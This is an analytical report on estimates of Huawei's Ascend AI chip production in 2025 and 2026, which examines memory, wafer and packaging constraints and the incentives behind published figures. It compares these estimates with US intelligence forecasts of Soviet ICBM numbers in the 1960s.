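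CXMT has not yet produced HBM in volume. One of Reuters' sources expected it to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months, while The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that it was already making small quantities. Either way, few of those stacks could have reached customers in finished chips by the end of 2026. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume.

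Yet Huawei was shipping chips with what it called its own HBM. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei designed the memory for the 950 itself but gave few details about production. Tom's Hardware names CXMT as Huawei's partner, but Downing found no named source for the HBM.

Part of the explanation may be that Huawei uses the term "HBM" loosely. It applies the term to the memory in both versions of the 950, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to LPDDR, the memory in phones and laptops. In a picture that supposedly shows the chip, the memory is too far from the processor dies to be ordinary HBM. CXMT already made LPDDR in large quantities, so Huawei could produce the 950PR in early 2026 without waiting for Chinese HBM.

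Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by matching each chip to a source of memory:

| Source of memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 | 910C | 280,000 |
| More of that stock, spared because Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025 | 910C | 150,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 950DT | 240,000 |
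| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

The 750,000 figure is a reported Huawei target rather than a count. The estimates of smuggled memory are even less reliable. Epoch AI treated two Samsung distributors' revenue above a normal level as sales of smuggled HBM and assumed a price of $15 per GB. It calls the result highly speculative. Reuters reports that HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. If buyers paid $45 per GB, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory, enough for about 27,000 950DTs in 2026 instead of 80,000.

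The number of chips with Chinese HBM, 240,000, is close to the forecast by Patel and colleagues mainly because the 950DT uses half as many HBM stacks as the 910C. With four stacks per chip and an 80% packaging yield, Huawei would use 1.2 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT. CXMT's total output would then be about 1.4 million stacks, 30% below what Patel and colleagues forecast.

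Even 1.4 million may be too high, because CXMT was struggling with HBM3 and aimed for mass production only by the end of the year. Nobody has published a count of the stacks it made. The forecast that Chinese HBM would be very scarce was probably right, and if anything a little optimistic. Patel and colleagues were wrong mainly in dismissing the alternative, slower memory, as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but needs less memory speed.

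Demand for the faster chip remained well above supply. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre, two-thirds of the number that Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM could support in 2026. In December, Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* that Huawei had asked prospective buyers of the next chip, the 960DT, to supply their own HBM. If they do, Huawei's output will depend partly on memory that does not appear in its own purchases.

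### Joining the parts

Packaging can ruin working dies and memory stacks. The factory has to place them on the interposer and make thousands of connections, and one faulty connection can spoil the whole package. Industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that about 75% of 910Cs survived this step, while Epoch AI assumes 80%.

Die yield does not include packaging losses. A wafer with 32 good dies has enough for 16 910Cs, which use two dies each, but only 12 will work at a 75% packaging yield. Each failure also wastes eight stacks of HBM, so Huawei uses nearly 11 stacks for every working 910C. If memory limits production, raising the packaging yield from 75% to 90% would increase output by a fifth with the same memory.

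The 950DT should be easier to package than the 910C because it has four memory stacks instead of eight. Both have two processor dies, so the 950DT has six parts and the 910C has ten. If each part had the same independent chance of attaching correctly, a 75% packaging yield for the 910C would imply a 97% chance for each part, and 84% of 950DT packages would work. This is only a rough estimate because some failures, such as a warped interposer, do not depend on the number of parts.

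Packaging could also limit the total number of chips if China had too few packaging machines. This is less likely than a memory shortage, because Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades.

### Eight months from wafer to chip

JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes eight months to make. According to 3DTested, about six of those are spent in SMIC's factory and two on packaging and assembly. The three months usually given for TSMC cover only the wafer, and packaging adds one to two months, for a total of four to five. SMIC's whole process therefore takes longer than TSMC's, but no more than twice as long.

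If SMIC opened a new line at the beginning of July 2026, the eight-month delay would mean no extra chips in 2026 and ten months' worth in 2027.

The factories also hold many unfinished chips at any time. At Morgan Stanley's rate of 7,000 Ascend wafers a month, SMIC and its packaging partners would have 56,000 wafers in progress, or two-thirds of a year's production. An analyst could count the wafers in progress at the end of a year toward that year or the next. JP Morgan counts dies at the wafer stage, so its figure for a year should differ from the number of chips Huawei delivers that year, even if both are correct.

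Shortening the process would give Huawei a one-time increase in chips. If the time fell from eight months to five over one year, and SMIC kept starting wafers at the same rate, 15 months' worth of chips would come out in 12. Deliveries would rise by a quarter that year, then return to their earlier level. An analyst watching deliveries might mistake the increase for new capacity.

Timing matters even more for memory, because CXMT's HBM production is growing fast. Epoch AI uses an estimate in which CXMT starts 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. With Epoch AI's five-month delay, chips finished in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT started 5,000 a month until December and then increased the rate steadily, it would have started about 111,000 wafers in that period, far fewer than the 360,000 you get by multiplying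 the end-of-2026 rate by 12. In Epoch AI's own model, allowing for growth and delay reduces the estimated number of Ascend chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

### The dies from Taiwan

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Two million would be enough for a million 910Cs, or about 750,000 after packaging losses. Patel and colleagues later estimated that there were more than 2.9 million dies, which would give almost 1.1 million 910Cs after the same losses.

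With a stock this large, an analyst cannot work backwards from Huawei's sales to SMIC's production. The calculation would be

dies from SMIC = dies used in packaging − dies taken from stock

and outsiders don't know how many dies Huawei took from stock each year. Two invented years show how much this matters:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies taken from the TSMC stock | 1.5 million | 0.3 million |
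| Dies from SMIC | 0.5 million | 1.7 million |
| Total dies used | 2 million | 2 million |
| Working 910Cs, at a 75% packaging yield | 750,000 | 750,000 |

Sales stay the same while SMIC's production more than triples. An analyst who saw only sales would conclude that SMIC had made no progress. Once the stock ran out, further growth at SMIC would suddenly show up in sales.

SMIC's dies can also pile up unused. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. The 805,000 chips contain about 1.5 million dies, and making them would have used 1.9 million at a 75% packaging yield. But they also expected SMIC alone to produce about 2.5 million dies that year. If they were right, Huawei ended 2025 with more unused dies than it had at the start, because it lacked the HBM to go with them. Estimating SMIC's output from Huawei's sales would then give too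 low a figure, even if every chip Huawei sold contained SMIC dies.

### When memory sets the output

Once the dies and the memory have arrived, the number of working chips is

chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Suppose that SMIC devotes 10,000 wafers a month to the 950DT for a year, with 82 good dies per wafer, and that Huawei gets two million suitable stacks of HBM:

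| | Dies | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Supply in the year | 9.84 million | 2 million stacks |
| Needed for each chip | 2 | 4 |
| Enough for | 4.92 million chips | 500,000 chips |

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many working chips Huawei can make. With a packaging yield of 80%, it gets 400,000. Doubling the number of wafers from SMIC would not change that total, but doubling the supply of HBM would raise it to 800,000.

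Huawei needs only about 1,000 of the 10,000 wafers a month to match its memory supply. Even if the estimate of SMIC's capacity were five times too high or too low, the number of 950DTs would not change.

Huawei could still put the other dies in the 950PR, which uses the same die. The number of 950PRs it could sell would depend on CXMT's supply of slower memory and on how many customers would accept a chip that reads its memory at two-fifths of the speed.

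## How well have estimates of Chinese AI chip output held up?

The market research firm IDC estimates that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI accelerator cards in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. A card is a circuit board that normally carries one packaged chip, so analysts can use this figure to check earlier estimates of chip output. Three of those estimates were within 25 percent of IDC's figure, but the US Commerce Department had put the maximum at 200,000. Nobody has published a comparable count for 2026.

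### The published totals

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave the department's figure in testimony to Congress on 12 June 2025. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes his assessment that Ascend "production capacity" for 2025 would be "at or below 200,000". That is an upper limit, but Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported it as the number of chips Huawei would be able to make.

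Others expected far more. TechNode reported that Mizuho, a Japanese broker, forecast shipments of 700,000 Ascends. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, gave the US government a report estimating that Huawei would sell a million in 2025. The Wire China, which reviewed the report, found that Nvidia had relied on outside researchers and banks and done no new modelling.

Unnamed insiders have described Huawei's internal plans to the press. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a September 2025 Bloomberg report published by Gulf News, gives the company's targets for the 910C and for dies. In March 2026 two insiders told Reuters that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of its new 950PR chips that year, according to RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026).

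According to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, US officials concluded in December 2025 that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. The same month, McGuire, a former official who helped design the US chip controls, published two much lower scenarios in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The market researchers at DIGITIMES forecast shipments for all Chinese vendors and expected Huawei to account for more than half.

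| Year | Date of estimate | Who | Figure | Unit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | May 2025 | Mizuho | 700,000 | Chips (910A, 910B, 910C) | Broker's forecast |
| 2025 | June 2025 | Commerce Department | 200,000 or fewer | Chips Huawei could make | Not stated |
| 2025 | 2025 | Nvidia | 1 million | Chips sold | Other people's estimates |
| 2025 | September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Packaged chips shipped | Model of dies and memory |
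| 2025 | September 2025 | Huawei insiders | Up to 1 million | Dies, including stock | Internal plan |
| 2025 | December 2025 | McGuire | 400,000 (high case 800,000) | Chips, all 910C | Assumptions based on public estimates |
| 2025 | 2026 | IDC | 812,000 | Cards shipped in China | Market data |
| 2025 | 2026 | Epoch AI | 800,000 | Chips produced | Estimate made afterwards |
| 2026 | September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs, using only Chinese HBM | Model of memory supply |
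| 2026 | September 2025 | Huawei insiders | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies in all | Chips; dies, including stock | Internal plan |
| 2026 | December 2025 | McGuire | 1 million (high case 2 million) | Chips | Assumed growth |
| 2026 | December 2025 | US officials | "A few million" | 910Cs Huawei could make | Not stated |
| 2026 | March 2026 | Huawei insiders | 750,000 | 950PRs only | Internal plan |
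| 2026 | April 2026 | DIGITIMES | More than 1.06 million | High-end accelerators | Over half of a forecast for all Chinese vendors |
| 2026 | 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | Chips; chips adjusted for performance | Model of each memory source |

### The estimates for 2025

Patel and colleagues' September estimate came within 1% of IDC's figure. Mizuho's May forecast was 14% too low, but Patel and colleagues had an advantage because much of the year's production was over by September. Nvidia's figure of one million was 23% too high.

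IDC's figure is itself an estimate. It covers cards shipped in China, so it would exclude any that Huawei exported and any chips that Huawei had finished but not shipped.

Huawei's revenue provides a partly separate check. Wu, in *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*, cites sources who put the company's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025. Dividing that by each estimate gives the average revenue per chip:

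| Chips sold in 2025 | Revenue per chip |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | $37,500 |
| 400,000 | $18,750 |
| 812,000 | About $9,200 |
| 1 million | $7,500 |

Reuters' sources expected the 950PR to cost about 50,000 yuan and a version with HBM about 70,000, or roughly $7,000 and $10,000. An average of $9,200 for the 2025 chips therefore looks reasonable, but $37,500 looks too high, since it is close to the $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's much more powerful B300. We can't use this check to choose between 700,000 chips and a million, because the revenue may include other parts of the systems that Huawei sells.

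McGuire's main scenario of 400,000 chips was probably about half the true number. McGuire described the high case of 800,000 as double the highest public estimates, but the figures from Mizuho and from Patel and colleagues were already public. McGuire credits Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. In their September report, Patel and colleagues gave 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026, so McGuire may have mistaken the 2026 forecast for the 2025 one.

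The mistake did little to weaken McGuire's argument that Huawei is not catching up with Nvidia. McGuire calculated that even in the high case, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025.

### Dies, chips and computing power

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from counting different things, such as dies rather than chips. Bloomberg's report of 1.6 million dies for 2026 corresponds to a plan for 700,000 chips. Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs with two dies each (1.2 million dies) and 100,000 of a newer chip with four dies each (400,000 dies).

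As the number spread, some people dropped the distinction. DanX's post on a semiconductor forum, *invezz news on Huawei*, gives the target as 1.6 million AI chips, up from a million in 2025. Someone who compared that with Patel and colleagues' 805,000 would conclude that Huawei planned to double its output, when it planned to make slightly fewer chips.

The stock of dies from TSMC has caused the same confusion. The Wire China calls it two to three million AI chips, and House Select Committee on China (2025), a letter from the committee's chairman to the Commerce Secretary, puts it at nearly three million chips. Both figures count single dies, which are enough for about 1.1 million working 910Cs after packaging losses.

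Bloomberg's figures also include dies Huawei already had in stock. A die TSMC made in 2024 could therefore count towards Huawei's output in 2026, so the 1.6 million figure does not measure how many dies SMIC was expected to make that year.

Two estimates can also have similar chip totals but different mixes of chips. Bloomberg's sources implied about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, which would use 600,000 of the million dies. If the other 400,000 dies went into single-die 910Bs, Huawei's total would be 700,000 chips, fairly close to IDC's count. Patel and colleagues expected 653,000 910Cs and about 152,000 910Bs, or about 805,000 chips. That mix contains 1.46 million dies, 46% more than Bloomberg's maximum, and would provide about 46% more computing power. IDC's total does not show which mix was right.

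Epoch AI tries to avoid this problem by converting chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same number of calculations per second on paper. A 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as about 0.5, so as Huawei moves from the 910C to the 950, its chip count grows faster than its computing power. With the product mix that Patel and colleagues expected, Huawei's 2025 chips come to about 590,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 would then mean about 86% more chips but only 50% more computing power.

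Even this unit depends on the number format used for the comparison. Epoch AI compares the 950 with the H100 on 8-bit calculations, but uses 16-bit calculations for the 910C because that chip has no built-in support for 8-bit numbers. The 950 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers at twice its 8-bit speed, so a customer whose models run well in 4-bit would get more out of it than the conversion suggests.

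Analysts also differ on which chips they count as AI chips. DIGITIMES expected all Chinese vendors to ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, 136% more than the year before. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, while IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards. DIGITIMES presumably left out many cheaper products. Its forecast for Huawei could therefore be well below Epoch AI's 1.5 million even if the two agree on how many chips Huawei will make.

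### Working backwards from 200,000 chips

An estimate of chip output implies an estimate of the wafers used. If SMIC gets 16 Ascend 910Cs from each wafer, it needs 12,500 wafers to make 200,000 in a year, or about 1,000 wafers a month. With Morgan Stanley's yield of 30% and a quarter of the chips lost in packaging, it needs about 1,900 a month. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's 7nm-class capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, so these chips would have used less than 5% of it on either calculation.

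Phones were probably using much of the rest. Huawei shipped 46.7 million smartphones in China in 2025 (Peng, *China smartphone shipments fall 0.6% in 2025; Huawei retakes top spot*). If every one contained a recent Kirin chip, making those chips took about 12,000 wafers a month at a 70% yield, 50% more than the average since 2023.

Other Chinese companies shipped about 840,000 AI cards. These would have taken up to 8,000 wafers a month if SMIC had made all of them and each had used as much silicon as a 910C, though neither is likely. Adding 12,000 for phones and 1,900 for Ascends gives a total of between 14,000 and 22,000 wafers a month. That leaves at least half of the 45,000 unexplained. The figure of 200,000 Ascends accounts for only a small part of this gap, since even 800,000 would add fewer than 6,000 wafers a month.

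The more useful question is which factor could have been low enough to hold SMIC to 200,000. The table starts from Morgan Stanley's rate of 7,000 AI-chip wafers a month, which at 78 dies per wafer would give about 737,000 910Cs in a full year. It then changes one factor at a time until the result falls to 200,000:

| Factor | Starting value | Value that gives 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month for Ascends | 7,000 | 1,900 |
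| Months of production that count | 12 | 3.3 |
| Yield of the dies | 30% | 8% |
| Packaging yield | 75% | 20% |

To explain the low figure, the two yields would have to be far below any that analysts have reported. A memory shortage can't explain it either, because 200,000 910Cs need only about 2.1 million HBM stacks, and Chinese buyers had obtained 13 million. The remaining possible explanations are the number of wafers and the number of months.

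The delay between starting a wafer and finishing its chips could account for most of the difference. If SMIC started 7,000 wafers a month from January 2025 and took eight months to finish the chips, only the wafers started from January to April would become chips that year. Those 28,000 wafers would yield about 246,000 chips. Any Ascend wafers that SMIC had started in 2024 would add to that number.

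So 200,000 may have been a reasonable estimate of the chips Huawei could make in 2025 from SMIC's dies, but not from all its dies. By Patel and colleagues' figures, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. If nearly all the 2024 chips had one die each, Huawei needed about 2.6 million dies for both years' shipments, including those lost in packaging. TSMC had supplied more than 2.9 million, so Huawei could have shipped all of those chips without any SMIC dies.

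The Commerce Department was almost certainly wrong about Huawei's total, but it might have been right about SMIC. Kessler's reported words do not limit the figure to SMIC, and he did not explain how the department reached it. The number of SMIC dies in the chips that Huawei sold in 2025 is also unknown. The House committee's letter cites TechInsights, which found TSMC dies in the 910C, but a few dismantled chips can't show which dies were in hundreds of thousands of others.

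The US officials' estimate of "a few million" chips in 2026 fails for a different reason, the supply of memory. To make three million 910Cs at 16 per wafer and a 75% packaging yield, SMIC would need to produce about 21,000 wafers a month, which is possible if the higher estimates of its capacity are right. But Huawei would also need 32 million HBM stacks, about two and a half times as many as China had obtained from abroad in total. The estimate makes sense only as the number of chips Huawei could make from its dies if memory were unlimited.

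### What is known about 2026

Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million matches the number that Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. This gives the estimate less support than a match between independent figures would, because half of Epoch AI's total is the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei reportedly planned. If Huawei misses its plan, both figures will be too high.

There should be enough wafers for 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI's mix needs about 5,500 wafers a month with the example yields of 40% for the 910C's dies and 58% for the 950's, and a packaging yield of 80%. Some of the 910Cs may also use dies from stock. The schedule is tighter, because Reuters' sources expected full-scale shipments of the 950PR only in the second half of the year. Huawei would then have to ship about 125,000 a month to reach 750,000.

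Wu's sources expected Huawei's AI chip revenue to reach about $12 billion in 2026. That is $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips, which fits the prices Reuters reported in March. But the forecast was based on orders, and Huawei has since raised its prices, by 60% for the 950DT according to the Straits Times. At an average price of $10,000, 1.2 million chips would bring in the same $12 billion. Even a final revenue figure would leave the number of chips uncertain unless Huawei also disclosed its prices.

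Liang reported that the 910C had sold out in China by August, but that does not help much in choosing between the forecasts, because a company can sell out whether it makes 300,000 chips or 1.5 million.

Huawei's claim to have overtaken Nvidia in China does little to test the estimates either. Huawei's Eric Xu made the claim in the autumn of 2026 but conceded that data on market share were hard to gather, according to a Russian report, ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). In 2025 Huawei would have needed to sell more than 2.2 million cards to beat Nvidia. By 2026 Nvidia was shipping only small batches of its H200 chip to China, so Huawei could have overtaken it without increasing its own sales.

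Even a reliable total for 2026 would not by itself test the forecast by Patel and colleagues, which covered only chips with Chinese HBM.

### Who gains from high or low numbers

People who defend export controls have a reason to prefer low estimates of Huawei's output, which suggest that the controls work. Kessler gave the 200,000 figure to lawmakers who were worried that China was catching up, but also told them not to take comfort from it, because China was investing heavily and improving fast. A low estimate can also weaken the case for strict controls if it persuades people that there is little left to worry about.

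Six months later, a high estimate supported the same administration's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, since part of its reasoning was that Huawei would soon produce competitive chips in large numbers anyway. Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei* contrasts the new estimate of millions with earlier forecasts of a few hundred thousand. A tenfold or greater increase in Huawei's output within a year would have needed much more memory than it had, though the officials may have had new information.

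John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee, opposed the H200 sales and asked for the evidence behind the estimate. He wrote that it was "far from clear" that China could make the 910C at scale without TSMC, "or even at all". His doubt supported his position too, but it concerned how many working dies SMIC could make, which the totals don't show.

Nvidia benefits from high estimates of Chinese output while US rules restrict its sales, because if Huawei can supply China anyway, the rules cost Nvidia money without depriving China of chips. Nvidia warned the government that Huawei's production and sales would "soar" if Nvidia stayed shut out. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called its Chinese competitors "giants", according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). The US Air Force had a similar interest in making its rival look strong during the missile gap.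 Critics pointed out Nvidia's interest, and Gregory Allen, an export control expert who supports the controls, told The Wire China that Nvidia was trying to scare policymakers.

The critics had a better case against how Nvidia used its number than against the number itself. Nvidia did not mention in its report that Huawei's chips are weaker than its own, and it claimed that Huawei had the flexibility to meet world demand. By Epoch AI's count, Huawei made 6% of the AI chips sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, or about 3% after adjusting for performance.

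Huawei has reasons both to overstate and to understate its output. Large numbers reassure customers who are deciding whether to build on Ascend, and they suggest to Washington that the controls have failed. Reports of scarcity help justify higher prices, and Huawei may face fewer new restrictions if it looks weak. In June 2025, two days before Kessler's testimony, Reuters reported that Huawei's chief executive had told Chinese state media that the United States was exaggerating the company's achievements. By September 2026, Huawei was advertising clusters of a million processors.

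Brokers such as Mizuho and Morgan Stanley sell research to investors who trade chipmakers' shares. SMIC's shares rose by more than 4% in Hong Kong on the day of Bloomberg's report, so a striking estimate of Huawei's output can be worth money to whoever has it first. This gives brokers a reason to produce novel estimates, but not obviously to prefer high numbers over low ones, since investors can profit from either. Patel's firm also sells research, and it campaigns for tighter controls on memory. Its forecast that Chinese production would collapse without foreign HBM supported that campaign, but the firm also rejected the government's low figure for 2025, and its own estimate was almost exactly right.

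The Commerce Department and Nvidia both erred in the direction that suited them when estimating output for 2025. Nvidia's estimate was off by less than a quarter, but actual output was four times the department's ceiling. A member of Congress who dismissed Nvidia's estimate as self-serving and trusted the government's would have been much further off.

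## When have such estimates come out too low?

The Commerce Department's ceiling of 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025 was about a quarter of what Huawei shipped. US intelligence agencies similarly underestimated Soviet missile numbers soon after the missile gap proved false. In October 1963 they forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1969. According to CIA's *Strategic Offense* (1969), it had 1,056 by April 1969, two more than the United States.

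### Soviet ICBMs in the 1960s

By 1963 the CIA and the other agencies could see Soviet launch sites in satellite images and no longer based their estimates on assembly plants that didn't exist. In NIE 11-8-63 they counted 18 complexes with about 220 launchers, roughly half of them operational. They could forecast the next year or two by working out when the Soviets would finish the rest, but to forecast 1969 they had to judge how many more launchers Soviet leaders would order.

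US intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders would stop well short of the American total. In NIE 11-4-63, *Soviet Military Capabilities and Policies, 1962–1967* (1963), since published by the State Department, they wrote that the Soviets were not trying to "outstrip or even match" US numbers. They expected Soviet leaders to rely on missile defences and very powerful warheads instead. In October 1964 the CIA and the other agencies added that the United States would detect and match a rapid build-up, that the Soviet economy was under strain, and that a few hundred launchers would be enough to deter an attack. They also doubted that the Soviets would build large numbers of any existing missile when better ones were on the way.

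In late 1965, when the CIA estimated that the Soviets had 224 operational launchers, the agencies raised their forecast to between 500 and 1,000, this time for 1975. The Soviets passed 1,000 about six years early. By October 1972 they had 1,527 launchers, according to the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*.

| Date of forecast | Forecast for | Main forecast | Air Force | Number reached |
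|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | Mid-1969 | 400–700 | 600–1,000 | 1,056 by April 1969 |
| October 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400–700 | 600–900 | Between 1,056 and 1,527 |
| Late 1965 | 1975 | 500–1,000 | At least 1,000 | 1,527 by October 1972 |

The Air Force came closest each time, but it had also estimated at least 120 launchers in June 1961, when there were four. A forecaster who always expects a large force will be right whenever the rival builds one, so its success is weak evidence of better analysis. The Navy, which had been nearly right in 1961, favoured about 400 in the 1963 forecast and was furthest off.

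The agencies' short-term forecasts were not too low. In March 1963 they expected 250 to 325 operational launchers by mid-1964, but in October 1964 they counted only about 200, because the Soviets had paused between missile generations. They then pushed their forecast of 400 to 700 launchers back by a year. Yet the Soviets had already begun digging single protected silos, a new kind of launch site, in about January 1964. In the first half of 1965, the State Department's *Memorandum to Holders of National Intelligence Estimate 11–8–64* reported that the agencies had identified about 125 of these silos, more than they had expected. The agencies raised their forecast for mid-1966 from about 300 launchers to between 350 and 400, but wrote that it was too early to change the forecast for 1970.

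Photographs could show a silo only after work on it had begun, and a silo took about a year and a half to finish. In October 1964 the agencies could therefore see most of the launchers that would be ready by the spring of 1966. For the four years after that, they could base their estimates only on their judgment of what Soviet leaders wanted.

That judgment was almost the reverse of the assumption behind the 1956 forecast of 800 bombers, which was that Soviet leaders would find it intolerable to be weaker than the United States. In 1963 the agencies inferred from the slow build-up that the leaders were willing to tolerate weakness for a long time. This was better reasoning because it rested on what the Soviets had done, but the agencies could not tell from past restraint how long it would last.

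The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* blames the agencies for failing to recognise the sacrifices that Soviet leaders would make to match or exceed American missile numbers. It links the build-up to the October 1964 fall of Khrushchev, who had held down military spending. His removal may help explain how large the force became, but not why the programme started, because the Soviets had already been digging the new silos for nine months.

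The CIA history also finds that the agencies underestimated the force in the 1960s by about as many launchers as they had overestimated it in the 1950s, though the error was a much smaller share of the total. The February 1960 forecast for mid-1963 was about 260 to 360 launchers too high, at four to five times the true number. The October 1963 forecast for mid-1969 was about 360 to 660 launchers too low, at 38% to 66% of the true number.

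### What capacity would have shown

A fresh look at Soviet construction capacity might have helped. By 1965 the Soviets had built 224 ICBM launchers and about 735 for medium-range missiles, and the agencies knew that the medium-range programme was ending. That would free labour, concrete and equipment just as work on the new silos was speeding up. Most of the medium-range launchers stood above ground and were simpler to build than silos, so the Soviets could not have built one silo for every medium-range launcher they stopped building. It is also not known whether they moved the same construction crews to the silos. But the agencies had good evidence that Soviet industry could build hundreds of launchers.

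In a 1957 special estimate, US intelligence agencies said that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in place two or three years after the first ten. That was badly wrong as a forecast for 1961, but the Soviets soon built launchers at that pace. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter 1974) cites an official US statement that the number in operation rose from 340 to 720 in the year to October 1967. The estimate therefore looks reasonable as a description of what a determined Soviet Union could do. However, the Soviets had a larger economy and more suitable missiles by 1967, so the later buildup does not prove that they could have built as quickly before then.

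The agencies could also have estimated too high by assuming that the new pace would last. The CIA paper of April 1969 projected about 2,500 launchers for 1974, assuming that the Soviets would keep deploying their largest missile, the SS-9, at the same rate. From 1969 to 1972 the Soviets added about 135 launchers a year, less than half the rate that projection required, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of ICBM launchers.

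### Wohlstetter's charge

The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, says that officials began to see the estimates as a problem in the mid-1960s, partly because of the unexpected growth. The dispute became public in 1974, when the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the belief that the United States regularly exaggerated Soviet forces and then built too many weapons in response. He collected 51 long-term forecasts from the Defense Secretary's annual statements to Congress and compared them with what the Soviets had deployed by 1972.

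| | Number of forecasts | Middle of the range ÷ actual number, on average | Forecasts whose high end reached the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 0.74 | 3 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0.77 | 2 |

The middle of the range was above the actual number in only two of the 51 cases. Wohlstetter argued that even these figures made the forecasts look too good, because each forecast included launchers that analysts could already see. Suppose the Soviets have 500 launchers finished or under construction, the forecast is 667, and the eventual number is 1,000. The forecast is two-thirds of the total, but it includes only 167 of the 500 additional launchers, or one-third. Wohlstetter found almost exactly these proportions for ICBMs. By contrast, when officials predicted only how many of the launchers already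 begun would be ready by a given date, they were 3% too low on average.

Wohlstetter thought that officials had overcorrected after the missile gap, that they assumed the Soviets shared a popular American view that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack, and that observers took every pause in construction as a sign that the programme was ending, when the cause might be bad weather or a change of missile. The last two explanations fit his data better than the first. In February 1962, only months after the missile gap was found not to exist, the Defense Secretary forecast 350 to 650 Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1967, and the actual number was about 570. This was one of the most accurate forecasts, when it should have been among the least accurate if overcorrection had been the main cause.

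Wohlstetter's 51 cases are weaker evidence than they first appear. Officials often forecast several future years in the same statement, so one mistaken belief could produce several errors. Almost half of the cases concern bombers, where the main mistake was to expect the Soviets to retire old aircraft sooner than they did. The series also begins in 1962, just after the large overestimates. Wohlstetter claimed only that officials had guessed low for much longer than the few years of the missile gap, not that they always did.

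*Rivals, but No "Race"* (Wohlstetter, 1974) continued the argument. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone objected in the same issue that nobody believed American estimates were always too high, and that the threat depended on the quality of Soviet missiles as well as their number. Officials had expected the Soviets to improve their missiles' accuracy, and to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile, sooner than they did. The United States had used these forecasts to justify building its own missile defences.

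*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that the United States seriously overestimated what the Soviet ICBM force could do in the 1970s.

Paul Nitze, a former defence official, recalled an estimate that the Soviets would deploy about 2,000 long-range missile-defence interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. They deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. According to Nitze, they did build an anti-aircraft missile, the SA-5, in about the numbers the Americans had expected for missile defence. As with the Badger bomber, analysts were roughly right about how much the Soviets could build but wrong about what they would build. Nitze also thought that American plans for missiles with several warheads had persuaded the Soviets to drop their missile-defence plans. If so, the estimate was too high partly because the United States had acted on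 it.

The columnist Joseph Alsop, who said he had invented the phrase "missile gap", thought intelligence officials had been even more complacent than Wohlstetter claimed. He compared defence spending to fire insurance, which people buy although their houses probably won't burn down. This is an argument for preparing for a large Soviet force, but it doesn't help estimate how large the force was likely to be.

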